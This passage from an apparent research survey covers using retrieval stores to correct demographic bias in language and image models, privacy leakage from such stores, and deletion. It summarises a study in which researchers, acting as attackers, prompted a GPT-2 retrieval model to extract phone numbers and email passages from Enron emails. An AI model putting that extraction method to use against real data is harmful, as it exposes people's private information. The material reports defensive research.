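where 0.75 is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1, and −0.15 is 0.80 − 0.95. Balanced outputs therefore require a store bias of 0.2, or 60% women.

Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion by experiment. They retrained the embedding model many times to favour documents about women, with little loss of search quality. Llama 405B, the largest language model they tested, gave balanced answers only when the retrieval bias was 0.32, meaning that documents about women outnumbered those about men by 32 percentage points. For political questions, the correction needed varied widely between models, and some models responded so little to the documents that no correction was enough.

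Most systems retrieve several documents at once, so their order matters too. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) gave each position in the list its own sensitivity, meaning how strongly a document in that position shifts the bias of the answers. Their formula predicted the output bias for new arrangements of documents in 17 of 24 settings. Some positions had negative sensitivity, so putting a document about a woman in one of them pushed the answers slightly towards men. The researchers also warn that a model that refuses every question scores zero on bias, so a useless system could look fair.

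### Steering an image generator with varied photographs

The clearest attempt to correct an image generator with stored examples is FairRAG, which Shrestha, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe in *FairRAG*. They added a store of 330,777 photographs of people to Stable Diffusion without changing its weights. For a prompt such as "Photo of an engineer", the program does the following:

1. It adds "with any age, gender, skin tone" to the search and finds the 250 photographs whose CLIP codes match best.
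2. It picks 20 of them, giving more weight to groups that are rare among the 250.
3. For each output, it takes one of the 20 and converts its code into a form that Stable Diffusion can read like an extra word of the prompt. A small added layer, which Shrestha and colleagues trained on other photographs, does the conversion.
4. It adds an instruction to copy the age, gender and skin tone of the person in the photograph.

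They tested the system on 80 prompts about occupations and other roles. Their diversity score is the entropy of the groups in the outputs divided by its maximum, so 1 means all groups are equally common. For two groups, a score of 0.273 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5, and 0.800 to about 76 to 24.

| Method | Age | Gender | Skin tone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion alone | 0.220 | 0.273 | 0.224 | 0.188 |
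| Naming a group in the prompt | 0.426 | 0.766 | 0.334 | 0.341 |
| Retrieval without steps 1, 2 and 4's corrections | 0.417 | 0.582 | 0.439 | 0.374 |
| FairRAG | 0.559 | 0.800 | 0.416 | 0.438 |
| The retrieved photographs themselves | 0.546 | 0.902 | 0.526 | 0.478 |

FairRAG more than doubled the combined score and also improved image quality, with FID falling from 85.3 to 51.8. Plain retrieval also helped a great deal, although Shrestha and colleagues note that their store is biased too. The outputs were more skewed than the retrieved photographs, whose gender score (last row) corresponds to a split of about 68 to 32. However, software labelled all the groups, and pictures without a detectable face counted towards the most common group, which lowers the scores of the outputs.

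Shrestha and colleagues call FairRAG more explainable than methods that rely only on a model's internal knowledge, but they didn't test whether people understood the system better. They measured diversity, image quality and how well the images matched the prompts. FairRAG also corrects Stable Diffusion's outputs without identifying what was wrong with its training data, and the same skew returns if the store is removed.

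Some later work on images changes the prompt instead. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user chooses a target, such as equal numbers of several skin tones, and a language model rewrites the prompt once for each group. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) also refines prompts, guided by a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts. These methods need no stored photographs, but in Shrestha and colleagues' test, naming the group in the prompt increased diversity less than retrieval did.

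*DebiasRAG* (2026) and *CatRAG* (2026) apply retrieval to bias in language models. *CatRAG* uses a small store of balanced statements with documented sources, such as "A substantial fraction of nurses are men", and also alters the model's internal representations so that it relies less on demographic cues. Such a store is easy to read and check, but its developers wrote it to counteract a bias they already knew about.

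### Privacy and copyright

Outsiders may be unable to inspect a store that holds patients' X-rays, private emails or photographs that the developer has no right to share. A model can also reveal its store's contents to people who have no direct access to the store.

In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 500,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company. They used GPT-2 and the same kind of store as Khandelwal and colleagues. Acting as attackers, they prompted the model with words that often come before a phone number, email address or web address, and counted how many real ones it produced. In a separate attack, they tried to recover whole passages.

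| Where the private emails were | Perplexity on emails (lower is better) | Personal identifiers recovered | Passages largely recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| In the weights only | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| In the store only | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| In both | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

The store leaked somewhat more identifiers than the weights did but slightly fewer passages, so neither is clearly safer. Using both gave the most accurate but least private model. When Huang and colleagues removed the identifiers from both the store and the training text, the model leaked none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to between 16.38 and 16.83. This works for phone numbers because software can recognize them. Private details without a fixed format are much harder to remove, and redacting names and places would also remove clues an investigator needs to tell which groups the text is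 about.

Later work suggests that the problem grows as models improve. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on 14 language models and found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more. Making a model stick more closely to its retrieved text makes it easier to trace but can also increase leakage. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in these systems and found that few of the proposed protections are mature.

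Lebensold and colleagues address the watermark problem with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one item can affect the output. Their program averages the codes of the retrieved images and adds noise. Adding or removing one image can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε set to 10 across all 10,000 generated images, FID was 10.9, compared with 14.4 when the model used only a public store.

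A factor of e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is loose. A stricter one would conflict with tracing, because replacing any single exemplar would change almost nothing. Replacing a thousand photographs of male surgeons could still have a visible effect, so an investigator could test for a skew involving a large group even when no individual image is traceable.

### What deletion leaves behind

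The main legal advantage of a store is that its owner can delete an item at once. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but removing one example's influence from trained weights is difficult. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) points out that text deleted from a store is guaranteed not to contribute to any later prediction.

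That guarantee covers only what the store contributes. If the model was also trained on the deleted text, its weights still encode what it learned. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) calls the result "simulated forgetting", and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that the underlying knowledge stays intact within the model. The Exemplar VAE has this problem because its store is its training set.

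*Memory Undone* (2026) explains that deletion also has to reach copies, caches and data derived from the original. The codes in a retrieval system are derived data. Blattmann and colleagues' generator reads only the code of a stored image, so if the photograph were deleted but its code were not, the image would still influence the output but could no longer be inspected.

Min and colleagues avoided the problem with the weights by training a language model only on public-domain text and openly licensed software, and putting copyrighted or private text only in the store. On eight kinds of text, mostly unlike the training data, average perplexity fell from 19.0 without the store to 12.0 with it. A similar model trained mostly on restricted text had a perplexity of 11.3, so the store closed about 90% of the gap. They say that keeping restricted text in the store lowers the legal risk but does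 not eliminate it. Privacy also remains a concern, because one of their stores held the same Enron emails from which Huang and colleagues recovered phone numbers.

This separation also makes the test for bias more conclusive. If the weights never learned from a stored item, deleting it has the same effect as building the whole system without it, and requires no retraining. But changing the store can't remove any skew the weights learned from their own training text, which in this case was 59% computer code and 27% legal documents.
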